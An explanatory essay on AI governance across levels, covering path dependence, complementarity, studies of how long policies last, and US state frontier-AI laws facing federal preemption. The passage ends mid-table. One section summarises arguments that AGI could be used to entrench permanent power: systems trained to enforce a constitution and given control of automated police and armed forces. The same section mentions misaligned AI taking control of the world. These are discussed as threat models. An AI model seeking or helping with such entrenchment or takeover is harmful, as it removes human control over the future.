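# How AI governance decisions at different levels shape each other and the long run

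## Levels of governance, path dependence and complementarity

AI governance is the mix of laws, institutions and voluntary commitments through which societies direct how people build and use artificial intelligence. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) follows the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* in defining governance as the process by which people organise, coordinate, steer and manage a society's activity. No single authority does this for AI. Companies write rules for their own models, towns decide whether to allow a data centre, legislatures pass statutes and diplomats negotiate agreements, often about the same technology and in the same year. A decision by one of them can block, weaken or enable what another wants to do. Some decisions also stay in force after the people who made them have left and the reasons for them no longer apply.

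Economists and political scientists studied path dependence and complementarity long before anyone legislated on AI. Path dependence means that early choices shape which later ones are likely or feasible. Measures are complementary when one is worth more if another is also in place.

### The levels and how they act on each other

A level of governance is a place where people make binding or guiding decisions. Six levels matter for AI, and people at each one have already made decisions about it.

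| Level | A decision on AI | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Four technology companies founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work out good practice for the most advanced systems | Voluntary |
| Municipality | San Francisco barred its own departments from using facial recognition in 2019 | Binds city departments |
| State | California in 2025 required developers of the largest models to publish their plans for managing severe risks | Binds those developers |
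| Nation | The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China | Binds exporters |
| Bloc | The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024 | Binds companies across the member states |
| International body | The 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021 | Guidance only |

The rows are ordered by geographic scale, which is little guide to how strong the rules are. A city ordinance can have more effect than a text that nearly every country has accepted. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, found that fewer than a quarter of the signatories to UNESCO's recommendation had worked with the agency to put it into practice, and the others faced no consequences.

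The simplest way for one level of government to influence another is to forbid it from acting. A national legislature can override state laws on a subject, which is called preemption, and a state can do the same to its towns. A government that cannot command another may be able to use funding to influence it. For example, a 1984 US federal law withholds part of a state's highway money if the state lets people under 21 buy alcohol, and every state now sets the minimum age at 21.

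Levels of governance also influence each other without money or command. One level can supply a template for another. In 2019 the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, adopted a set of AI principles, and the leaders of the G20 group of large economies committed themselves to principles drawn from it. Roberts and colleagues point out that voluntary technical standards can also become legal requirements when a legislature writes them into a statute. One level can also draw on another's expertise, as the EU did when it drafted an AI Act that relied on standards bodies to spell out what its broader requirements mean. The drawback is that companies do much of the work in standards bodies and have the least to gain from strict protections.

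The slowest way for one level of government to influence another is to create a constituency. Suppose a state requires safety audits of AI models. Within a few years, there are firms that sell audits and staff who trained to do them, and both have a reason to lobby against any attempt by the national legislature to abolish the requirement.

Many of these bodies overlap, and none is in charge. Political scientists call this a regime complex, and they call governance with many independent centres of authority polycentric. Roberts and colleagues apply both terms to AI at the international level but call the complex weak, because most of its members work separately. They think this has harmed work on general AI principles, but that talks on autonomous weapons have little to gain from coordination with technical standards for business software. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) draws on the political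 economist Elinor Ostrom to argue for many centres, since overlap gives resilience and different societies can try different rules. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes the tension between central and local authority through subsidiarity, the principle that authority belongs at the lowest level able to exercise it effectively. Problems too large for local bodies move up, while the value of self-government is a reason to keep them local. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that this picture of governance fits only commercial AI, because rival military programmes have no contact through which trust could grow. That seems too strong as a general claim, given that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms treaties while running rival nuclear programmes. But it has some support. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, a Chinese delegate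 said that US export controls damaged the prospects for international cooperation.

### Path dependence in the strict sense

In its loose sense, path dependence means only that earlier events affect later ones, which is uncontroversial. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) gives an example from the sociologist Andrew Abbott in which the past matters but nothing makes the current path hard to leave. An organisation that has enrolled 40% of its potential members is in a very different position if it used to have 10% of them than if it used to have all of them.

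Pierson prefers a strict sense of path dependence, which covers only processes with increasing returns. In such a process, each step along a path makes the next one more attractive relative to switching, so leaving becomes harder over time, even if the path began by accident.

The economist W. Brian Arthur traced increasing returns in technology to four conditions. Large set-up costs reward people who stick with one option. Users get better at what they already use. Many products are worth more when other people have them too. People also back the option they expect to win, which helps it win. Several of these conditions applied to railways. According to *Path Dependence*, an economic history article, new lines nearly always took the gauge of the lines they joined, even where the engineers favoured a different one, and an existing line had little reason to convert unless its neighbours did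 too.

The economic historian Paul David, who made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example of path dependence, later extended the argument to institutions in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994). He reasons that people can coordinate without central direction because shared experience has given them matching expectations about each other. He also compares an organisation's internal codes and channels of communication to long-lived machinery. The economist Douglass North went further and argued that whole sets of institutions reinforce one another. People adapt to the rules they find, and North observed that if those rules reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates.

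### The urn

The Pólya urn, a simple game of chance, shows why timing matters so much here. Pierson takes it from Arthur as the basic picture of increasing returns. A large urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. A player draws a ball at random, returns it with a new ball of the same colour, and repeats. The share of red balls settles in every run, but at a different value each time, and before the first draw every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely.

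The expected final share is easy to calculate. If the urn holds n balls and r of them are red, the next draw is red with probability r/n, so the expected share of red after that draw is

(r/n) × (r + 1)/(n + 1) + (1 − r/n) × r/(n + 1) = r/n

On average, a draw leaves the share of red balls unchanged, so the expected final share equals the current share. With one ball of each colour, that is 50%. If someone who wants red to win adds a red ball before the first draw, two of the three balls are red and the expected final share rises to 67%. If she waits until the urn holds 51 balls of each colour, the extra ball makes 52 of 103 red and the expected final share rises to about 50.5%. The probability that red ends with a majority rises from 50% to 75% with the early ball and to about 54% with the late one.

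The urn example makes early action look better than it is, because the person with the extra ball knows from the start which colour she wants. Legislators often don't know which outcome to aim for. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) illustrate this problem with a pandemic in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. Border closures work best before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it, and may no longer work by the time officials have good information. They expect a similar problem with AI systems that spread quickly and acquire abilities nobody predicted. Early decisions have more influence but are also more likely to push in the wrong direction, a risk the urn example leaves out.

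Pierson adds that real social processes probably have a few stable outcomes, whereas the urn has a continuous range of them. Historians of politics call a period a critical juncture when several such outcomes are still possible and the choice among them has lasting effects. Increasing returns explain why the effects last. They also imply that a juncture need not look important at the time, since a small event can shift the outcome if it comes early enough, as the extra ball does in the urn.

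### Why politics is prone to it

Pierson's main claim is that these processes are more common in politics than in markets, and harder to reverse there. Much political action is collective. Joining a new party or funding a campaign makes sense only if enough other people do the same, so groups that have already organised keep a large advantage. He cites the political scientist Theda Skocpol, who counted every voluntary association that had ever enrolled more than 1% of Americans. Of the 40 such groups founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that mark for at least five decades and ten were still above it at the end of the century. These figures are consistent with the theory but don't prove it, because a group might also last because people keep wanting what it offers.

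Politics also relies on rules that bind everyone, including those who oppose them. Unlike a dissatisfied employee, who can look for another job, a dissatisfied citizen usually cannot opt out of a law, so she adapts to it. She trains for the occupations it rewards and builds relationships around it, so she would lose more if it changed. Whoever holds authority can also use it to rewrite the rules in their own favour, so that a small advantage grows, a mechanism that is missing from Arthur's list for technologies.

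It is also hard to tell which policies work. Firms can learn from prices and profits, but a government may wait years for a policy's results and still be unable to tell which part of it failed. People also tend to filter out evidence that contradicts what they already believe. Mistaken beliefs about politics can therefore persist much as institutions do.

All this matters more because mistakes are hard to correct. A poorly designed agency seldom has a competitor ready to take over its work. Elected politicians face the downsides of a change now, while the benefits arrive under someone else. In 1981, for example, President Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Lawmakers also often make laws hard to undo on purpose, because they expect their opponents to hold office one day.

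How hard a governance decision is to reverse depends a good deal on its legal form. Kolt and colleagues list the US executive order on AI of October 2023 alongside the EU's AI Act. President Trump revoked the order with a signature in January 2025, whereas amending the Act requires agreement from the European Parliament and the member states' governments, although some provisions can be changed through quicker procedures. Pierson also concedes that governments can sometimes force a jump from one path to another, as Britain did when it adopted the metric system. In that case, switching was fairly easy once everyone did it together.

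### How common is costly lock-in?

The best-known critics of this literature, Liebowitz and Margolis, accept that history matters but doubt that it often traps people in bad outcomes. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they separate three claims. The first is that an early choice has lasting effects, though it may still be a good choice. The second is that the choice turns out badly for reasons nobody could have known. The third, which they call third-degree path dependence, is that the choice was a mistake people could have avoided, or could correct now for a net benefit but do not. Only third-degree path dependence is a market failure, and they think it is rare.

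Liebowitz and Margolis criticise an example of Arthur's in which the first person to choose between two technologies gets a payoff of 10 from A and 4 from B, so she picks A. A's lead then grows, and everyone after her picks A as well, although B would give everyone a higher payoff once it had over thirty users. They argue that the outcome depends on what the users know. If users know the payoffs and expect a large market, they can all choose B from the start. If nobody knows the payoffs, the choice of A is bad luck. A lock-in is both costly and avoidable only if someone knows that B is better and still fails to profit from it, for instance by buying the rights to B and subsidising the early users. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that, with 100 expected users, the owner of B could profitably spend up to 2,090 on such subsidies, compared with at most 1,450 for the owner of A.

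Their main historical case is the home video recorder. Sony launched its Betamax format in 1975 and had the US market almost to itself for nearly two years. Machines using the rival VHS format went on sale there in the summer of 1977, could record for four hours, and outsold Betamax within months. On their account, VHS overcame Sony's head start because it offered the longer recordings buyers wanted. Other writers had cited VHS as an inferior format that won through luck and momentum.

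For markets this is a strong reply. It is much weaker for political institutions, because the remedies it relies on are missing there. No investor can patent a well-designed regulator and collect the gains from it, as Pierson points out, and property rights and capital markets are themselves products of earlier political choices. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) themselves write that less is known about settings outside markets. Still, part of the critique survives the move to politics. Pierson grants that policymakers gain little from knowing that lock-ins exist if they cannot tell in advance which choices will produce one. Anyone who predicts that a particular AI law will prove permanent should be able to say what would stop later legislators from repealing it once they see something better. (Whether advanced AI could itself make a political order permanent is a separate question from how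 sticky ordinary laws are.)

Another doubt is whether institutions really stay stable for long periods between rare moments of choice. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen argue that slow, piecemeal changes can matter as much as sudden ones. Their opening example is the British House of Lords, which grew out of informal consultations between the Crown and great landowners in the thirteenth century and had become a chamber of hereditary members by the early nineteenth. It still sits under the same name, but most of its members are now appointed.

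One pattern in this research is drift, in which a rule's text stays the same but its effects change because the world around it does. For example, some AI statutes apply only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, called a compute threshold. Kolt and colleagues report that the computation used to train models grew four- to fivefold a year on average between 2010 and 2024. At fourfold growth, developers whose models start at a tenth of the threshold reach it in about 20 months. A duty that legislators wrote for a handful of companies could thus come to cover many more without a vote.

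### Complementarity

Path dependence concerns the order of decisions over time, while complementarity concerns decisions that hold at the same time, perhaps at different levels. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of research on organisations, takes its general definition of complementarity from the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, who call two things complements when doing more of one raises the return from doing more of the other.

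For two measures that a government either adopts or does not, a short inequality states this exactly. Let V(x, y) be the net value of a situation, where x is 1 if the first measure is in place and 0 if it is not, and y does the same for the second. The measures are complements if

V(1,1) − V(0,1) > V(1,0) − V(0,0)

The left side is what the first measure adds when the second already exists. The right side is what it adds on its own.

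In a hypothetical example with illustrative numbers, a state considers requiring AI developers to undergo safety audits, and the federal government considers licensing auditors. Each policy costs 2. Either one alone has a benefit of 1, because audits by unqualified firms reveal little, and licensed auditors have little work if developers aren't required to hire them. Together, the two policies have a benefit of 7.

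| | No federal licensing | Federal licensing |
|---|---|---|
| No state audit duty | 0 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| State audit duty | 1 − 2 = −1 | 7 − 4 = 3 |

The audit duty adds 4 when licensing exists and subtracts 1 when it does not, so the inequality holds. If both governments want to raise the total, neither will act alone, because that would lower it from 0 to −1, and neither will withdraw once both have acted, because that would lower it from 3 to −1. Inaction and joint action are therefore both stable, although joint action is better, and which one a country ends up in depends on its history.

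Other pairs of measures are substitutes. If either measure alone yielded 5, the second would add a benefit of 2 at a cost of 2, so there would be no reason to have both. Much of the disagreement over whether national law should displace state law comes from different views about whether national and state measures are complements or substitutes.

Complementarity helps explain why a sensible reform at one level can fail. The state in the example might pass its audit duty first and count on the federal government to follow. Until the federal government acts, the state runs a programme that costs more than it yields, and an evaluation in the second year would correctly report a loss. Opponents can then repeal the duty before the federal half is in place. Something similar happened when companies bought computers. AcaWiki's *Beyond the productivity paradox*, a summary of work by Erik Brynjolfsson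 and Lorin Hitt, reports that firms that combined computers with decentralised work practices were about 5% more productive than firms that did neither, while firms that bought computers and kept their old practices could end up worse off. No one in a federation controls both halves of the change, as a company's management does.

If the state cares about the total across both governments, acting first is worthwhile whenever the probability that federal licensing will follow is above 20%. If each government pays its own costs and counts only half of the benefit as its own, the required probability rises to 60%, although joint action would still be stable once reached. A credible federal promise, or a state law that takes effect only when licensing begins, would change this calculation at almost no cost.

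The same structure makes existing arrangements hard to replace. *The Matrix of Change*, an article on business reorganisation, cites a mathematical result by Milgrom and Roberts that interactions among the parts can make it impossible to introduce a complex new system if each part decides for itself. An arrangement across several levels can therefore persist despite widespread agreement that another would be better, because each separate change looks like a loss to whoever must make it. The economist Masahiko Aoki's model of institutions adds a less hopeful case, in which each side prefers a different stable arrangement. Coordination alone does not then determine which arrangement prevails, and the outcome may depend on which side has the power to impose its choice.

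## How long the effects of a policy last

Pierson argues that political choices are hard to reverse, but his argument doesn't establish how long they last in practice. A law's age is a poor measure of how long the effects of passing it last. A law may be 60 years old because voters have wanted it all along, and they might have passed it two years later if it had failed the first time. To measure the effect of passing it, a researcher has to compare what happened with what would have happened if it had failed.

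### Close votes

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff made this comparison by tracing more than 800 US state policies that voters had narrowly approved or rejected in referendums since 1900. He counted a vote as close if it fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, usually 50%. *Persistence in policy* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces the abstract of his paper.

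Economists call his method regression discontinuity. A policy that wins 70% of the vote differs from one that wins 30% in popularity and many other ways, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of winning. Policies that win 50.5% and 49.5% are much more alike, and a chance event such as rain on polling day could have reversed either result. The researcher plots later outcomes against vote share, fits one curve to the policies that failed and another to those that passed, and measures the gap between the curves at the threshold. If nothing else changes abruptly at that point, the gap is the effect of passage.

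Freitas-Groff estimates that passing a policy raised its chance of being in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies passed within a few years or decades, and the gap closed much more slowly after that. The 100-year figure is the least certain because only votes held before about 1923 are old enough to be included.

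Charities that fund policy campaigns typically assume that a win adds about five years to the time a policy is in force. Freitas-Groff thinks the true average is probably at least 100, but his data more firmly support about 40, which is still eight times what the charities assume. If a win makes the policy 40 percentage points more likely to be in force throughout a century, it adds 40 years within that century, or somewhat more because the gap starts out wider. For the total to reach 100, the gap would have to shrink by less than 1% a year after the first century, a period for which he has almost no data.

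If Pierson's theory explained this persistence, policies would build their own support as people adapted to them. Freitas-Groff looked for this and found no evidence of it, nor any sign that voters change their minds once a policy has passed. The explanation that best fits his data is that people stop paying attention. A question tends to reach the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then returns to its normal level, and few people try to repeal the policy if it passed or revive it if it lost. This is path dependence only in the loose sense. The policy survives because few people actively oppose it, which suggests that a determined campaign could still remove it.

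Few things predicted which choices would last. Topic, political leaning and fiscal impact made little difference. Persistence was somewhat lower for policies that directly affected many people or had received heavy news coverage before the campaign. It also seems lower where compromise is possible, because legislators can settle on a smaller tax rise, and bills that fail in Congress often pass later in a weaker form. Both patterns are reasons for some caution in applying the headline figure to AI laws, which attract a lot of attention and leave plenty of room for compromise.

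Results from close votes may also not carry over to lopsided ones. *Structural Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) reports that school spending narrowly approved in local votes raises house prices nearby, but places that approve or reject spending decisively may differ from those near the threshold, so the effect there could differ in size or even in sign. Freitas-Groff tried to gauge this problem for his own results with a simulation. For policies with more than 55% support, the effect of passage after a century was about a quarter smaller, because popular policies are more likely to pass eventually anyway. He found a similar pattern of persistence in smaller samples of congressional legislation and of referendums outside the United States.

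Freitas-Groff measured whether a policy, or some version of it, was in force, not whether it made anyone better off or changed what people value. His measure misses drift, because it counts a policy as in force however much its effects have changed. It also leaves out effects elsewhere, and a state that passes a law may change the law in other states too. DellaVigna and Kim (2022), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, examined over 700 state policies and found that, between 1950 and 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was whether nearby states already had it. Since 2000, political alignment has been the better predictor.

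### When the losers try again

Narrow defeat is often temporary. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) applied the same method to 1,640 local referendums on whether to spend public money on preserving open land, held in 1,031 US municipalities between 1988 and 2012. Over the next five years, municipalities where a measure had narrowly failed held an average of 0.47 more such referendums than those where one had narrowly passed, and approved 0.28 more. Much of the difference in the number of referendums held appeared within the first year.

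When municipalities that had narrowly lost a first vote tried again, support rose by almost 11 points. Gill and colleagues found no systematic change in the amount requested, the method of funding or the election date, so better proposals do not explain the later wins. Voters may have warmed to the idea through repetition, or the first result may have been unusually low. The data cannot show which is true, or whether both votes concerned the same piece of land.

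These results are compatible with Freitas-Groff's, though they appear to conflict. A municipality that narrowly passes a measure starts one approved measure ahead of a municipality that narrowly rejects one. If the second municipality makes up 0.28 of a measure in five years, the first is still 0.72 of a measure ahead. Gill and colleagues also report that, on average, conservation funding never catches up in the municipalities where the measure failed. Freitas-Groff likewise found that the gap narrowed quickly in the early years but remained large afterwards. Land purchases are also an unusual policy, because a municipality can buy another parcel later, whereas a state that has banned something has little reason to ban it again.

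*Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* (2023) explains that outcomes several years after a referendum may reflect later referendums as well. Building on earlier work, it separates the effect of one narrow win from the effect of the policy's later wins and losses. This distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to fund a campaign, because a win today adds less if other supporters would keep trying after a defeat and might have won later than if nobody else would try. Freitas-Groff estimates that a successful campaign has an effect of around 60 percentage points when nobody else would try, on the strong assumption that a win has the same effect on the first attempt as on any later one.

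### Effects that outlive the policy

A policy can also keep affecting people after its repeal. Between 1573 and 1812, the Spanish colonial authorities in Peru and Bolivia ran a forced labour draft, the mita, to supply workers for silver and mercury mines. According to MIT News, 200 communities had to provide a seventh of their workers, and in any given year the draft took 3% of all adult men in Peru.

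In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, Dell (2010) used regression discontinuity to compare places just inside the boundary of the mita, a forced labor draft, with places just outside it. She estimates that about two centuries after the draft ended, it still lowered household consumption by around 25% and raised the share of children with stunted growth by around 6 percentage points. She traces the effect through land ownership and public goods. Districts under the mita historically had fewer large landowners and lower levels of education.

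Freitas-Groff looked only at whether policies stayed in force, while Dell looked at how a policy affected people's lives long after it ended. A repealed AI law could also have lasting effects through the companies or professional habits it left behind, and a count of laws in force would miss them.

But studies of this kind have a statistical weakness, which the economist Morgan Kelly described in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Neighbouring places resemble each other for many reasons, including soil, climate and language. If a historical institution covered one region and incomes happen to be low across that region, the two will be correlated even if neither caused the other. Ordinary significance tests treat each place as a separate piece of evidence, which exaggerates how much evidence there is. Suppose 200 districts fall into ten clusters of 20, and the districts in each cluster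 are practically identical. The researcher then has about ten independent observations, and a test that assumes 200 will understate the standard error by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. A result that appears to be 4.5 standard errors from zero is really only about one standard error away. Kelly's check is to replace the historical variable with artificial noise that varies smoothly across the map. If the noise explains modern outcomes about as well as the history does, the original result is weak evidence.

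Dell partly guards against this problem by comparing places that are close together, but there is only one mita boundary, and places on the same side of it may share more than a history of forced labour. Selection is also a concern across the literature, because researchers tend to write about institutions that left visible traces, and colonial Peru must have had many regulations that left none. Freitas-Groff's sample is better here because it includes policies that disappeared. Dell's study is good evidence that effects can last for centuries, but it gives little indication of how often they do.

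### The wash-out objection

Many philosophers who care about the distant future doubt that anyone alive today can predictably improve it. They think the effects of an action fade, or "wash out", as later events overwhelm them. They usually treat human extinction as the exception because it is permanent. People who accept both claims conclude that anyone who wants to help the distant future should work on preventing extinction and leave the quality of that future to later generations.

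Some arithmetic shows why the objection is strong. Suppose that the effect of a law has a half-life of 50 years, which is Freitas-Groff's rough estimate for his policies, and that this rate never changes. After 1,000 years, 20 half-lives have passed and about one millionth of the effect remains. Stretching the half-life to 500 years only postpones this to year 10,000. In general, if an effect disappears at rate h(t) in year t, the share left after T years is

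exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

If the rate of loss is constant and above zero, this share tends to zero. Some of the effect lasts forever only if the rate falls so quickly that its total over all future years is finite. Freitas-Groff's rate falls over time, so assuming a constant half-life is too pessimistic for the policies he studied. But a single century of data cannot show whether the rate would keep falling fast enough.

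The philosopher William MacAskill replies to the objection in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He says an effect must meet three conditions to escape the objection. It must be path dependent, meaning that history could easily have gone another way. It must be extremely persistent, lasting for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. And it must predictably change the expected value of the future, even the very distant future. The effect of the labour draft that Dell studied meets the first condition, but two centuries is far too short for the second. It would also have trouble meeting the third, because an observer in 1573 could have foreseen that the draft would hurt the men it took, but very probably not that it would leave villages poorer two centuries after it ended.

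MacAskill also argues that extinction is less of an exception than people assume. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos. If both chances are 50%, the region stays empty in only a quarter of cases. Someone with no view on whether the replacements would be better or worse than humans should then value preventing extinction about 75% less than if there were no replacements. The problem is greater for an AI takeover, because the AI systems would probably build a civilisation of their own. Calling that outcome bad for the distant future requires judging that the AI civilisation would be worse than a human one, and sceptics consider that kind of judgement hopeless. This is a good argument against treating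 extinction as the only exception, but by itself it gives no reason to think that anything else lasts.

### How a society's course could become fixed

MacAskill describes what might last using a definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can. Under this definition, a feature of society is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Liebowitz and Margolis dispute a different kind of lock-in, in which people are stuck with something worse than an available alternative. Under the definition MacAskill uses, a society could also lock in something excellent.

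Under this definition, a feature can be locked in even if it could be changed or keeps changing. A ruler who could give up power at any time but never will has still made the future more predictable, and so has an event that starts a lasting cycle of booms and slumps. The boundary isn't sharp, because the definition depends on what counts as notable uncertainty, and MacAskill treats lock-in as a large amount of predictable path dependence.

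The most detailed mechanism for making a policy last is an institution that AI enforces. MacAskill imagines a government that dominates the world and wants to make its constitution permanent. It first trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It then gives that AGI enough control over the police and the armed forces, by then largely automated, to stop anyone from building a rival force. It stores copies of the original AGI in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. As the working systems learn and change, officials or other AI systems can load the original and ask whether the current ones still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton about the US Constitution. Two countries could also use the method to enforce a treaty, if each could verify what the other's systems were trained to do.

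Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that error correction can preserve digital information almost perfectly, and that many copies could vote on hard cases so that a random change in one of them would not matter. They conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution, it could last for at least millions of years. They claim only that this would be feasible once AGI exists, not that anyone will do it.

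Very long lives would remove another source of change. According to an LSE blog post on US elections (2015), a legislator who barely wins a seat may keep it for decades because of the advantages of incumbency, and she tends to keep voting much as she did at the start of her career. Old age eventually ends every such career, but MacAskill argues that medicine that stopped ageing, or digital copies of people's minds, could remove that limit. In his example, Stalin could have used such technology to live indefinitely and staff the Politburo and the army with copies of himself.

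Leaders who do die could still design their successors. Societies change partly because children don't fully share their parents' values. If most future minds are AI systems, the people who make them will choose what those systems want. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens built to be incapable of wanting to rebel. MacAskill points out that even without a dictator, a well-meaning society could give every new mind the moral views of its own time and so lose the fresh thinking through which moral views improve. People might also edit their own minds to make a religious or political belief unshakeable.

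These technologies would give people more control over the future, but rivals could still disrupt their plans, which is why concentrated power matters so much to MacAskill's argument. Competition between countries, companies and ideologies has upset many settled orders in the past, and one dominant government would end most of it. An order could also last without a dominant government if defence became much easier than attack, because each group could then keep whatever it held at the start. MacAskill thinks this might be true of star systems, and if so, the rules for first allocating them would have extremely long-lasting effects. New inventions would also cause less upheaval as fewer remained to be made.

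He adds that nobody needs permanent power at the outset. A government that can secure itself for ten years might use them to secure the next 20, and those to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity. The argument depends mostly on the doubling. Suppose that each stage has a 95% chance of success. A government that has to renew its hold every ten years has about a 0.6% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If each stage is twice as long as the one before, it has a 36% chance of completing 20 stages, which would take more than ten million years. A sceptic should question whether any government could make its power twice as durable at each stage with no loss of reliability. If one could, even a short grant of emergency powers would be risky, which is one reason to give temporary commitments a firm end date.

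### From decades to millennia

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. This figure is his personal judgement and is not derived from a model. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread around their average. In a simplified example, the future will be either excellent or worthless, and an observer today gives each a probability of 50%. The variance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the excellent outcome. This product is 1/4 today, and to cut it by a third, to 1/6, events would have to move the observer's p to about 79% or 21% by 2100. That would be a big shift for one century, but most of the uncertainty would remain.

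Freitas-Groff found that policies last much longer than many people had assumed, but his result is not early evidence for this view. A million years is 10,000 times as long as the longest period in his data, and the causes of persistence are also different. The policies he studied last because people lose interest in them, while MacAskill's scenarios depend on people who care intensely about the outcome and can defeat everyone who wants a different one. Freitas-Groff's data contain no cases like that. If anything, he found less persistence for the policies that attracted the most attention.

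The historical evidence only partly supports MacAskill's argument. His list of rulers who tried to stamp out rival beliefs, including Mary I of England, Hitler and Pol Pot, shows that people with power often try to entrench their values. But Elizabeth I reversed Mary's religious settlement within a few years, and the regimes of Hitler and Pol Pot ended in military defeat. The Albigensian Crusade is a better example of lasting success, because the Cathar faith it attacked had vanished from Europe by 1350. Even in that case, the lasting effect was the destruction of a belief, which is much easier to make permanent than a system of government.

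MacAskill replies that past instability is a poor guide because its causes are about to disappear. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the historical record settles the matter, but it makes the argument depend on technology that does not yet exist, above all the ability to give an AI system a precise goal that it keeps for ever. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this. They add that if people keep building more powerful systems without learning how, the likely result is a world controlled by misaligned AI rather than a return to ordinary politics.

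An institution that keeps learning may also come across an argument that changes its values, or one that exploits a flaw in its reasoning. It could prevent this by restricting what its AI systems are allowed to think about or, in the extreme, by halting philosophy and technological progress. But a society that stopped making progress might be unable to handle an unforeseen threat. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman still think it more likely than not that an institution could remove nearly all internal sources of drift if it wanted to. This is a reasoned guess that no one has tested yet.

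If AGI arrives within a few decades, a law passed now could shape the next several millennia by lasting just long enough to affect who holds power, and under what rules, when the technologies for lock-in arrive. MacAskill wrote that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 77%, on one definition. If they are right, the law would need to last about 20 years, well within the range that Freitas-Groff studied. MacAskill gives the American founders as a possible example, because they wrote liberal values into a constitution that could still be in force when the United States builds very advanced AI. Those values might then shape whatever follows.

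For an ordinary law to matter by this route, three uncertain conditions must hold. The law must still be in force, or have left lasting effects, when the decisive period comes. It must change what happens then, and lock-in must follow. If each condition has a 40% probability given the ones before it, the probability of all three is about 6%. That could still matter a great deal if the stakes are large enough, but only to someone who can tell whether the law's influence would be good or bad. Philosophers call the difficulty of judging this "cluelessness".

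## State laws on frontier AI and the fight over federal preemption

Congress can displace a state law even if the state never repeals it. Since 2025, the White House, some members of Congress and much of the technology industry have tried to displace state laws on AI. The most contested of these laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

### How the state laws reached Congress

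The best-known threshold in these laws came from a federal order that President Biden issued in October 2023. It required companies to notify the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener used the same threshold in a bill, SB 1047, which covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that it would give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

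Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but relied mainly on disclosure. Developers above the threshold must report serious incidents to the state, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. By the time Newsom signed the bill, President Trump had revoked the order that the threshold came from.

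New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million threshold. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill with the same two thresholds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Illinois lawmakers then passed SB 315. *A view from DC*, a column published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the Illinois bill as a response to the California and New York laws and suggests that its passage prompted the federal proposal that soon followed.

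That proposal came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On 4 June 2026 they released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). On 23 July they introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

### What the federal bills took from California

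| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Over 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Minimum revenue for any duty | None | None | $50 million a year | None |
| Line for heavier duties | None | $500 million revenue a year | $500 million revenue a year | $50 million revenue and $1 billion AI spending over three years |
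| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion damage | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |

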